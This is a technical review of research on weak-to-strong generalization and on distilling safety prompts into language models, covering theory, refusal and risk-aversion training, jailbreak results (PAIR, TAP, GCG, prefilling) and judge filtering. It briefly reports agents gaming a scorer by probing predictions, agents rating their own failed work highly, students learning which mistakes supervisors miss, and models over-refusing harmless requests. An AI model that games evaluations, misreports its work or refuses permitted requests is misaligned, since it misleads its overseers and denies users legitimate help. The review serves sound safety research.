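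The 97% probably overstates what a developer could expect elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some kept the luckiest of many training runs. Some also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Still, the best method also worked on maths and coding tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop it. A second method worked on maths but not coding. When the researchers tried the 78% method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

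Other recent work changes what the student imitates. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that ordinary distillation, even on-policy, reaches its optimum when the student matches the weak teacher's behavior or a target built from it. A common alternative, reviewed in *Allspark* (2026), is to transfer only the change that training made to the weak model.

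*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the two approaches, using a small model trained on maths as the teacher. Plain distillation raised the larger student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 38.9 to 54.4, above the teacher's 51.8. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the student fell from 26.3 to 25.9, close to the teacher's 26.0. The researchers suspect that the student picked up the teacher's limitations, though 0.4 points is a very small drop. Their own method takes the change that maths training made to the small model's predictions and adds it to the large model's predictions. Trained on this target, the student scored 56.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 27.0 on IFBench.

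### Why a student might not copy its teacher's errors

The theory of transcendence explains how a student can average out varied errors. Weak-to-strong theory also covers teachers that make the same mistake every time.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a crude teacher that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. The student is a simple classifier that uses a pretrained language model's representation of the text, in which reviews with similar meanings have similar representations.

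Two reviews are neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other. The argument works only if most of the reviews that the teacher mislabels have neighbours that it labels correctly, and if the student usually gives neighbours the same label. To copy the teacher's mistake on one review, such a student would have to disagree with the teacher on the correctly labelled neighbours. That would raise its training loss, so it fits the teacher's labels better overall by not copying the mistake.

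For a student that always gives neighbours the same label, one of their theorems reduces to

$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\text{disagreement with teacher}+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is now the teacher's error rate and $c$ measures how widely the correctly labelled examples connect to the mislabelled ones. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of examples, $c$ is 0.8 and the student disagrees with the teacher on 10% of examples, then the student is wrong on at most 8%.

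A student can also do well on inputs that the teacher never labelled, for a similar reason. If an unlabelled review has enough neighbours with mostly correct labels, the student extends those labels to it.

Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews and report the worst of five training runs. Among the reviews the teacher had labelled, the teacher got 11% of the negative ones wrong and the student got 4% wrong. On the positive ones, the teacher got 33% wrong and the student 35%, so the student improved on the teacher only for negative reviews. Among reviews the teacher had not labelled, the student got 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong.

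The correction fails if the student can learn the teacher's rule too easily. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It then reproduces every label the teacher gave, including the mistakes, and learns nothing about the other reviews.

A student also fails to correct its teacher's mistakes if the teacher makes the same mistake on all similar requests. If the teacher answers a request to "jimmy" a window but refuses paraphrases that use "force", the student has some reason to refuse both. But paraphrases of a burglary request set in a novel are usually set in a novel too, and the teacher also answers those. The student can copy that exception without contradicting any of the teacher's other answers.

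### How large the gain can be

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to how badly it fits the teacher's labels. Their theorem covers tasks with a numerical answer. Write $T$ for the true function, $W$ for the weak teacher, $S$ for the trained student and $d$ for the average squared difference between two functions. Then

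$$d(S,T)\;\le\;d(W,T)-d(S,W).$$

The last term is the misfit, the error that the student still makes on the teacher's labels after training. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least this amount. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

In the proof, the functions that the student could learn form a region, with the truth inside it and the teacher outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. The region has to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The line from the student to the truth then meets the line from the student to the teacher at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, the student could get closer to the teacher by moving slightly towards the truth, so it wouldn't be at the nearest point. The inequality then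 follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

In simulations and on three sets of molecular data, the gain was close to the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. It also relaxed the convexity requirement by letting the student be a mixture of several models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

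When the student can represent the teacher's function exactly, it becomes a copy of the teacher. The misfit is then zero, so the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

If the truth lies outside the region of functions the student can learn, its disagreement with the teacher, or misfit, can reflect lost accuracy. Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of their stronger and weaker networks and found that misfit now corresponded to how much accuracy the student lost. The same thing happened without a swap when both networks had little pretraining data, because the larger network had learned the poorer representation. Disagreeing with the teacher therefore makes a student better only if the student has the better representation of the task.

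*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) calls the same condition complementary knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy if each model gets some questions right that the other gets wrong.

### Does the gain extend to safety?

Most of this research measures accuracy. *Can Native Safety Travel?*, from October 2026, is the most direct test of whether a larger student can gain safety from a smaller teacher. The teacher is SafeLM-1.7B. Its developers rewrote unsafe web pages in its pretraining data, turning the worst into refusals and educational articles. The model stays safe after later fine-tuning, but it is poor at general tasks.

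The researchers distilled the teacher on-policy into a standard model of the same size and into two larger Llama models. A second loss, on ordinary instruction data, preserved the students' general abilities. The Llama models split text into tokens differently from the teacher, so the researchers grouped tokens that covered the same stretch of text before comparing probabilities. When they skipped this step for the smaller of the two Llama models, it was less robust than one with ordinary safety training.

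They then fine-tuned every model on school maths problems. The problems are harmless, but training on them tends to make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests before and after the maths training, and average accuracy on four general tests.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
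| Safety-pretrained model, 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Standard 1.7B, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Standard 1.7B, distilled | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3B, ordinary safety training | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3B, distilled | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama 8B, ordinary safety training | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

The distilled students kept more of their safety than models with ordinary safety training. They were also far more capable than the safety-pretrained model, but none was safer. The student of the same size was as safe as that model before the maths training, but afterwards it answered more than six times as many harmful requests. The larger, more capable students did even worse.

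The distilled models were also not always safer than those given ordinary safety training. On JailbreakBench, one of the four sets, the distilled 8B model answered 18% of requests after the maths training, compared with 15% for the ordinarily trained model. In a harsher test on the 1.7B models, the researchers mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data. Once these made up 20% of the data, the distilled model was no safer than the ordinarily trained one, while the safety-pretrained model remained much safer than both.

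The paper also states that in self-distillation, when the teacher is the student itself with a safety prompt, the student can't become safer than the teacher. This is a remark in its review of earlier work, and none of its experiments test it.

Students can also fail in ways that average accuracy doesn't reveal. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies four training methods to two datasets of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. It examines cases where the student becomes confidently wrong on examples in the teacher's blind spots, and proposes variance in the student's confidence as an early warning. A confidence loss could make such errors worse, because it reinforces the student's confident predictions, whether right or wrong.

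A capable student may also learn which mistakes its supervisor can't see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could happen when AI agents do safety research under human review, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training would remove the mistakes that reviewers catch, so those left would mostly be ones that reviewers are unlikely to notice.

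The outlook is better where researchers can measure a failure directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce problems such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. The agents could test each method against a benchmark, whereas an imitating student learns only from its teacher's answers.

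### What carries over to self-distillation

A context-distilled student starts with its teacher's weights, so it doesn't have the knowledge its teacher lacks that produces much of the weak-to-strong gain. Charikar and colleagues' theorem also guarantees no improvement for a student that can fully reproduce its prompted teacher, because the guaranteed gain depends on misfit, the student's remaining disagreement with its teacher after training.

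The confidence loss could even backfire. In the burglary example, the untrained student begins with "Sure" 80% of the time and the prompted teacher does so 5% of the time. The loss rounds the student's 80% up to 100%, so with $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target for "Sure" would be $0.25\times0.05+0.75\times1$, or about 76%. Training would therefore preserve most of the student's compliance. Relying on the student's own predictions helps in weak-to-strong training because they are usually better than the teacher's, but here the student starts out less safe than the teacher.

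A model may also be a poor judge of a copy of itself. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026) found that agents reviewing their own work mostly rated it four or five out of five, even when the work had failed. A weak-to-strong rating method distinguished good work from bad more reliably. The paper attributes the high scores to the acting and reviewing agents sharing the same pretrained assumptions. A prompted teacher and a student trained from the same model also share those assumptions.

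*A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* proves that a student can surpass a weak teacher by using latent knowledge from its own pretraining. In self-distillation, the student could similarly surpass its prompted version if the safety prompt brings out only part of what the model knows. For instance, a model with the safety rules in its context might answer a burglary request set in a novel, even though it would recognise the request as harmful if asked directly whether it was.

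Burns and colleagues found signs of such hidden knowledge. They trained a linear classifier on correct labels to read answers from a large model's internal activations, and it was right 72% of the time. When they first fine-tuned the large model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time. That was noticeably better than the answers of a model fine-tuned on weak labels. Imitating a flawed teacher had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, even though its outputs still contained some of the teacher's errors. But finding them required correct labels, which aren't available in context distillation.

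The amount of hidden knowledge also depends on how good the prompt is. On many tasks in the same study, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them on correct labels. If a safety prompt works that well, there is little hidden knowledge left for distillation to uncover.

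## How does the student score against its own prompted teacher?

When researchers score a student and its prompted starting model on the same requests, the student often does better. In the clearest case, the students in *PolicyAlign* answered fewer disguised harmful requests than the prompted model and refused fewer harmless ones. Other reported gains are harder to interpret, either because the student also became more reluctant to answer harmless requests or because the researchers didn't publish the teacher's scores.

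### Same model, same requests

*PolicyAlign* bases its safety policy on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and uses harmful requests that a frontier model wrote to violate that policy. The student trains on-policy on these requests, and only the teacher has the safety policy in its context. The paper also reports results for the starting model with the safety policy in its system prompt.

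The table shows both models' scores at temperature 0 on three sets of requests. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised with tricks that people have used on real chatbots. Fortress contains adversarial requests about national security and public safety. XSTest contains harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Model (prompted / student) | WildJailbreak attack success | Fortress attack success | XSTest requests answered in full |
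|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% / 11.2% | 9.4% / 7.4% | 68.8% / 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.1% / 8.5% | 24.2% / 13.6% | 71.2% / 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% / 12.4% | 43.2% / 15.4% | 85.2% / 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.6% / 4.8% | 16.6% / 7.2% | 82.4% / 90.4% |

Broader refusal can't explain these gains, because the students answered more of the harmless requests than the prompted models did. They answered slightly fewer than the unprompted models, which answered 92% to 96%. The students had almost no room to improve on plain harmful requests, since the prompted models already answered fewer than 1% of them.

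The choice of training requests may explain why the students handled harmless requests better. A policy in the prompt is present for every request, so it can lead a model to refuse a question about killing a Python process as well as one about killing a person. But every training request was harmful, so the students were never trained to copy the teacher's refusals of harmless ones.

The lower attack success is harder to explain. The paper suggests that models don't reliably follow long policies that they only read in a prompt. The team also selected training requests by comparing the probabilities the student assigned to its own unprompted reply and to the teacher's reply, and kept the requests with the largest difference. When trained on randomly chosen requests instead, the Qwen2.5-7B student answered 25.9% of WildJailbreak requests and 28.0% of Fortress requests. These rates are still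 lower than the prompted model's, so the selection accounts for only part of the gain.

The teacher also changed during training. After each step it moved 1% of the way towards the current student, so after 50 steps about 40% of its weights came from later versions of the student. The table compares the student with the teacher as it was at the start of training. The team didn't test the teacher from the end of training, which had both the policy in its context and much of the student's training.

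Ye and colleagues, whose teacher by default does not update with the student, found a similar pattern on a safety task that involves classifying hateful text, where the score measures judgement rather than refusal. On 500 test examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 75.3% with the safety prompt, and its student scored 79.6% without it. The scores were 72.7% and 78.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 69.5% and 83.1% for Llama-3.2-3B.

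A difference of four points on 500 examples could be chance, but students also beat the prompted model on medical questions, maths and puzzle games. On medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 66.4% with the prompt and 76.3% after distillation. Students trained off-policy on the teacher's answers also beat the prompted model on the hateful-text task, by 2 to 14 points, so on-policy training wasn't essential.

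Practice probably accounts for much of the student's advantage over its teacher. The students trained on examples from the same datasets as the test, while the prompted model had only its instructions. Without a prompt, Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.7% on the hateful-text task, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so it presumably often failed to give a usable answer. A student that has practised the task can apply the prompt's instructions more consistently than a model reading them for the first time. The improvement is real, but it gives little evidence of how the student would respond to someone trying to get around a rule.

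### A teacher that knows which requests are harmful

Most work on refusals gives the teacher more help than an ordinary safety prompt would. In their OPSA method, Fu and colleagues use a frozen copy of the model as the teacher and put one of two prompts before each request. For harmful requests, they tell the teacher that the request is harmful and that its "only allowed action is to refuse." For harmless ones, they tell it that the request is safe and forbid refusals and disclaimers. The student gets neither prompt.

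The teacher is therefore told whether each request is harmful, while the student has to work that out. This makes the teacher a good source of corrections, but nobody could deploy it without first labelling every incoming request. Over-refusal is also hard to compare, because only the teacher is instructed not to refuse harmless requests.

Small models often comply with a harmful request even after a prompt has labelled it as harmful. To find a prompt that works, the team measured what it calls the teacher flip rate. For a prompt $c$,

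$$\text{TFR}(c)=\frac{\text{harmful requests answered unsafely without } c \text{ but safely with } c}{\text{all harmful requests}},$$

with replies at temperature 0. A request doesn't count as a flip if the model already refused it, or if the model still answers it with the prompt.

GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate prompts that varied in strictness, length and framing. A mild one, "As a responsible model, never comply with harmful prompts; refuse silently," flipped 11% of requests for Qwen3-0.6B. The strictest of the three prompts the team studied in detail flipped 77.5%. Among these three, prompts that flipped more requests always produced less harmful students. With three prompts per model, this order would occur by chance one time in six, but it held for all three models the team tested.

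Besides the opening words described earlier, the teacher corrects formatting, such as the word "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold text, presumably because compliant replies often start with a heading. Fu and colleagues compared their OPSA student with one from ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes a model on refusals that its prompted version has already written. The ThinkSafe student still diverged from the teacher throughout the reply, including in the opening. The OPSA student matched the teacher more closely on opening words and formatting.

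OPSA reduced attack success on HarmBench from 63.0% to 0.25% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 35.7% to 1.8% for Qwen3-8B, and from 88.2% to 25.0% for R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Averaged over five models, OPSA beat ThinkSafe by 4.0 points on a combined score for safety and over-refusal, and by 3.0 points on reasoning tests.

Part of the gain over the starting models could come from the students refusing more requests in general. On WildBenign, a set of harmless requests, the unprompted starting models refused at most 0.5%, while the OPSA students refused between 7.6% and 20.8%. Qwen3-1.7B, the student with the lowest attack success, refused the most.

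A comparison of losses on Qwen3-0.6B supports the same conclusion. The team tested forward KL, reverse KL and an equal mix of the two, and used the mix for its main results.

| Loss | Average attack success | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Reverse KL | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Equal mix | 15.4% | 6.4% |

Each reduction in harmful answers came with more refusals of harmless requests. The result also counts against the argument in *PolicyAlign* that reverse KL is better for safety.

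### Estimating the teacher's score

Fu and colleagues do not give the prompted teacher's attack success, but their flip rates allow a rough estimate. If $a_0$ is the unprompted model's attack success, the teacher's is

$$a_T=a_0-\text{TFR}+r,$$

where $r$ is the share of requests that the model refuses without the prompt and answers with it. The paper doesn't report $r$. Assuming that it is zero, Qwen3-0.6B with the strictest prompt should have an attack success of $83.2-77.5=5.7\%$.

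The table gives this estimate for three models and three prompts, alongside each student's measured score. The training runs are smaller than those behind the main results, with only 96 harmful requests each.

| Model | Prompt | Estimated teacher | Measured student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mild | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| | Strict | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| | Strictest | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mild | 44.0% | 41.9% |
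| | Strict | 5.0% | 15.9% |
| | Strictest | −3.3% | 9.3% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Mild | 79.2% | 75.8% |
| | Strict | 53.2% | 40.1% |
| | Strictest | 34.0% | 34.7% |

For Qwen3-0.6B, each student scores within about a point of its teacher's estimated score, as expected if distillation copies the teacher's safety, good or bad.

The other two models don't follow this pattern. The estimated attack success for Qwen3-1.7B with the strictest prompt is negative, which is impossible. The prompt supposedly flipped 66.3% of requests on a model that answered only 63.0% of them harmfully, so the two figures must come from different conditions. The paper's appendix gives a temperature of 0.6 for the safety scores, while the flip rate uses temperature 0. With the strict prompt, the Qwen3-1.7B student did 11 points worse than its teacher's estimated score, while the R1-Distill student did 13 points better.

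The comparison has two known biases, in opposite directions. Leaving out $r$ makes the teachers look safer than they were. The team also picked each student's best checkpoint using scores that include HarmBench, which makes the students look better than they otherwise would.

More training data may help a student become safer than its teacher. When the team trained on the full set of 40,000 requests with the strictest prompt, the attack success rate against the R1-Distill student fell to 25.0%, nine points below the estimate for its teacher. The student also refused fewer harmless requests than the students from the small runs, so broader refusal doesn't explain the improvement over them.

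Broader refusal may explain more of the difference between prompts. The paper says harmfulness falls at higher flip rates "with no corresponding increase in over-refusal," but its own averages show one. For Qwen3-0.6B, students of the mild prompt refused 0.3% of WildBenign requests, and students of the two stricter prompts refused 24.8% and 23.5%. These averages vary widely with the mix of training data, but the other two models show the same rise.

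### Learning from a few words per reply

In on-policy training, the teacher often has to correct a reply that the student has started badly. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the teacher succeeds. The student writes the first $t$ tokens of a reply to a harmful request, and the prompted teacher writes the rest. The teacher rescue rate is the share of these replies that a judge rates safe as a whole. Early in training, this rate drops steeply as $t$ increases, so the teacher's corrections become less reliable later in a reply.

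The team therefore limits how much the student writes. Every 50 steps, it measures the rescue rate for openings of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens and sets the limit to the longest length at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of replies. In its main example, the limit started at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 at step 50, once the student had begun to open its replies more safely.

It also filters the tokens on which the student trains. At each position, the method compares the student's most likely next token with the teacher's. It keeps the position in three cases:

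- The teacher turns towards refusal, for instance with "But" where the student would write "The".
- The teacher examines the request where the student carries it out, as with "check" in place of "make".
- Either model names a risk, with a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous".

A language model sorts these words into lists before training begins. Everything else drops out, including differences of style such as "handle" for "approach".

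For Qwen3-1.7B, the filter kept only about 7 tokens per reply, compared with 654 in ordinary on-policy distillation. These tokens accounted for about 7% of the total divergence between teacher and student during training, so most of the divergence had little to do with safety. The size of the divergence is also a poor guide to which tokens to keep. With the same number of tokens, selecting the positions with the largest divergence gave an attack success rate of 14.7%, compared with 10.0% for the word lists.

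Liu and colleagues then compared their students with the frozen teacher. They report that the Qwen3-1.7B student achieved 137% of the teacher's safety gain over the unprompted model, and the Qwen3-4B student achieved 103%. If these percentages refer to average attack success on the paper's four sets of harmful requests, they imply the teacher scores in this table.

| Model | Unprompted | Teacher (implied) | Ordinary distillation | Filtered student |
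|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6% | about 18.8% | 16.5% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.6% | about 2.7% | 5.8% | 1.9% |

The smaller student leads its teacher by about ten points, and the larger student leads its teacher by less than one. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher gave a slightly safer student for the smaller model and a less safe one for the larger.

Another measurement supports the finding for the smaller model. By the end of training, replies that the student began and the teacher finished were safe more often than replies that the teacher wrote alone. The student had plenty of room to improve on the teacher, which by this estimate still answered nearly one in five harmful requests even though its prompt, as in OPSA, labeled them as harmful.

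According to the paper, the student learns to refuse without picking up the teacher's hesitations and changes of style, so it becomes more decisive. The team's tests on Qwen3-1.7B fit this explanation. The length limit alone cut attack success from 16.5% to 13.9%, the token filter alone to 10.8%, and the two together to 8.9%.

The filter may also help in a way that the paper doesn't discuss. Its first two rules keep a position only when the teacher is more cautious than the student. They don't keep a position where the student starts to refuse but the teacher favours complying, so the student learns to imitate the teacher's caution more than its lapses. The word lists also add an outside judgement of what a safe reply looks like, and the theory of distillation suggests that a student needs one to improve on its teacher reliably.

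All of these students refused more harmless requests than the starting models did, so broader refusal could explain part of the gain.

| Model | Over-refusal, unprompted | Ordinary distillation | Filtered student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.2% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 1.4% | 5.4% | 14.6% |

On Qwen3-1.7B, where the student's lead over its teacher was largest, filtering improved safety without adding refusals. On R1-Distill-7B, filtering cut attack success from 24.4% to 3.9% but nearly tripled over-refusal. The paper doesn't report the teacher's own over-refusal, so the students may have beaten their teachers partly by refusing more.

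### Caution with money instead of refusals

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of distillation to train a different safety trait, caution with the model's own money and other resources. The hope is that a badly motivated but risk-averse AI system would accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people, rather than gamble on rebelling as a risk-neutral one would.

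They define the right amount of caution with a utility function for a gain or loss of $x$ dollars:

$$u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}.$$

A coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to an agent with this function, so the agent prefers a certain $40. It should still take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5, because the aim is to make it somewhat cautious without making it refuse to gamble.

The benchmark asks a model to choose between gambles and scores how often it picks the one with the highest expected utility. In one question, the first option gives an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and the second a 78% chance of winning $890,000. With either option, the model loses $70,000 if it doesn't win. The first option is correct because the benchmark's utility function gives both prizes almost the same value, and the first option has the smaller chance of loss.

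The teacher was a frozen copy of each model with a constitution in its prompt, which is a first-person description of the model's character. The student trained on its own replies to 960 open-ended dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid one, and none of the dilemmas used the benchmark's format. The team tried twelve constitutions, and the table shows each model's best student alongside that student's teacher.

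| Model | No prompt | Prompted teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 87.3% | 85.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 84.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 85.8% | 39.3% |

The Gemma students matched their teachers, while the Qwen students closed less than a third of the gap to theirs. The larger Gemma student scored 2.7 points above its teacher, but that could be chance, since the test had 600 questions and the team picked the best of twelve students by this score.

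Dhoot and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the difference between the two families. The Qwen students improved early and then levelled off. The Gemma students barely changed over the first few million tokens of training and then improved sharply.

A failure to fit the training data doesn't explain the Qwen results. At the end of training, the Qwen3.8-27B student in the table diverged from its teacher by about 0.012 per token, compared with 0.021 for the Gemma-4-31B student. The Qwen student was closer to its teacher than the Gemma student was on the training dilemmas, but much further from it on the benchmark.

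Two details of the set-up may have contributed. The team trained only a small set of added weights, and on the Qwen models these weights did not cover the attention parts of many layers. The benchmark also instructed every model to return only its choice without explaining its calculations, although the constitutions call for writing the calculation out first.

The Qwen students did much better on four variants of the benchmark that the team ran without that instruction. One variant made the decision part of a longer piece of work, one required the model to act through a software tool, one gave the probabilities in words, and one had the model divide a budget. The best Qwen students averaged 90% and 95% across the four, and both beat their own prompted teachers. Models trained directly on the benchmark's format scored between 46% and 57%. The team chose these students before running the variants,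 so the high scores don't come from picking whichever students happened to do well on them. However, each variant has only 64 to 70 questions.

A model can raise these scores by being cautious about everything, much as it can lower attack success by refusing more requests. A fifth variant tests for this with gambles that the model should accept, and the Gemma-4-31B student was too cautious on every one. On another set of questions designed to catch excessive caution, the same student's score fell from 82.0% before training to 61.5%. Too much caution may therefore explain its small lead over its teacher on the main benchmark. Training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards over later ones, a trait that the constitutions didn't target.

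### What adaptive attacks show

None of these papers tested the prompted teacher with an adaptive attack, so it is unknown whether the student would be safer than the teacher under one. The closest evidence comes from *PolicyAlign*, where the student was safer than the prompted teacher on WildJailbreak and Fortress, which are fixed lists of disguised requests. Adaptive attacks on the students alone give mixed results.

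Fu and colleagues attacked their students with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Their method worked best against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reasoning, such as an intention to give clear instructions. No prefilling attempt succeeded against the Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B students, and at most 3.6% succeeded against the other three. This makes sense because the method mostly corrects opening words.

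The students did less well against PAIR, an adaptive attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR succeeded in 13% to 34% of attempts against them, down from 30% to 50% against the starting models. ThinkSafe's students resisted PAIR better on three of the five models. The attacker was Mistral-7B, a small model, so a stronger attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

Repeated jailbreak attempts also succeeded for most requests. The team combined each request with 113 human-written jailbreak templates and sampled three replies to each combination, making 339 attempts per request. Against the Qwen3-8B student, only 0.7% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt worked for 61.6% of requests. Against the other four students, at least one attempt worked for more than 96% of requests.

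Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B students on 100 harmful requests with three attacks: PAIR, TAP and GCG. TAP resembles PAIR but tries several ways of rewriting the request at once. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model begin its reply with a compliant phrase.

| Qwen3-4B | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted model | 28% | 26% | 21% |
| ThinkSafe student | 5% | 10% | 12% |
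| OPSA student | 2% | 4% | 37% |
| Filtered student | 0% | 0% | 17% |

The filtered student stopped every PAIR and TAP attack but was only slightly better than the unprompted model against GCG. The OPSA student was easier to break with GCG than the model it started from. Distillation from a safety prompt can therefore make a model much better at refusing rewritten requests but more vulnerable to an attacker with access to its weights.

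## Does checking the teacher's answers before training let the student pass it?

A student can become safer than its prompted teacher if a judge removes the teacher's unsafe answers before training, because the student then imitates only the remaining answers. How much this helps depends on whether the judge catches the teacher's mistakes. Several well-known safety methods include such a check, but the discard rates are known for only one. In that method, the judge removed so few answers that imitation probably accounts for most of the gain.

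### How a filter changes what the student copies

The developer samples the prompted teacher's replies to each request. A judge, usually another language model, marks each reply as safe or unsafe. The developer discards the unsafe replies and trains the student on the remaining requests and replies, without the safety prompt. In a variant called best-of-N sampling, the judge scores N replies to the same request and the developer keeps only the highest-scoring one.

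Suppose the teacher writes 1,000 replies to harmful requests and 200 are unsafe. A judge that catches 90% of unsafe replies and rejects no safe ones leaves 20 unsafe and 800 safe replies, so 2.4% of the training data is unsafe. More generally, if the teacher is unsafe with probability $u$, the judge catches a share $c$ of unsafe replies and wrongly rejects a share $r$ of safe ones, the unsafe share of the remaining data is

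$$\frac{u(1-c)}{u(1-c)+(1-u)(1-r)}.$$

A student that copied this data perfectly would answer 2.4% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for its unfiltered teacher. Perfect imitation would still make the student no safer than the filtered teacher.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, work out how closely a student has to match the filtered answers to benefit. Let $\alpha$ be the share of replies to a request that the judge accepts. The filtered distribution has a KL divergence of $-\ln\alpha$ from the original one, and no other distribution made up only of accepted replies is closer. If $\delta$ is the divergence that remains between the filtered distribution and the trained student, the judge will reject at most $1-e^{-\delta}$ of the student's replies. They use this to compare the student with the unprompted model, but the same argument works for the prompted teacher. The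 student is sure to pass the judge more often than its teacher if

$$\delta<-\ln\alpha.$$

In the example, the judge accepts 82% of the teacher's replies, so the student needs to come within about 0.2 of the filtered distribution, measured over the whole reply. If the judge accepted 99.65%, the student would need to come within 0.0035, which is hard to reach. The guarantee is most useful when the judge rejects many of the teacher's replies, and it covers only what the judge counts as safe.

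### When the judge misses the same mistakes

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the teacher removes far fewer errors. Suppose 100 of the 200 unsafe replies answer requests set in a novel, and the judge accepts all of them because it, like the teacher, treats fiction as harmless. It catches 90 of the other 100. That leaves 110 unsafe replies among 910, or 12.1%. If all the teacher's failures involved novels, the judge would remove none of them and the student would learn to fail 20% of the time.

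Testing the student with the same judge would miss every harmful answer to a request set in a novel. Even a better judge wouldn't catch everything, because some traits can pass to the student through replies that look harmless to any judge.

Even if the judge has no blind spot, filtering leaves the highest share of unsafe replies on the requests that the teacher fails most often. Suppose the teacher's 20% failure rate comes mostly from a difficult fifth of the requests, on which it fails 95% of the time, while it fails on 1.25% of the others. For every 100 replies to the difficult requests, the judge accepts the 5 safe ones and 9.5 of the 95 unsafe ones, so about two thirds of the accepted replies are unsafe.

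The developer then has two imperfect options. The first is to sample one reply per request and discard the replies that fail the check. Only 2.4% of the remaining examples are unsafe, but difficult requests shrink from 20% of the examples to about 3.5%, so the student gets little practice where it most needs it. The second is to keep sampling until every request has an accepted reply. This keeps the difficult requests in the data, but about 13% of the examples are then unsafe.

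Best-of-N sampling has a similar limit, because even a perfect judge can't pick a safe reply when every sample is unsafe. With a 20% failure rate on every request, the chance that four independent replies are all unsafe is only 0.16%. At a failure rate of 95%, it is 81%.

A safety judge also does little about over-refusal, since it will usually accept a refusal of a harmless request as safe.

### Constitutional AI and Llama 2

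Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, corrects unsafe answers instead of discarding them. A model trained only for helpfulness answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle picked at random from a list of sixteen, and then rewrites the answer. The team repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each of about 183,000 requests. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, the student, on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers, without showing it the principles or the criticism.

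The teacher here is a model with a principle and its own draft in context, so it can revise its answer, which the student can't do. No separate judge checks the result, and any harmful content left after the last revision goes into the training data. In human comparisons, the student was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either. Adding a stage of reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge compared pairs of replies, produced a less harmful model than the supervised stage alone.

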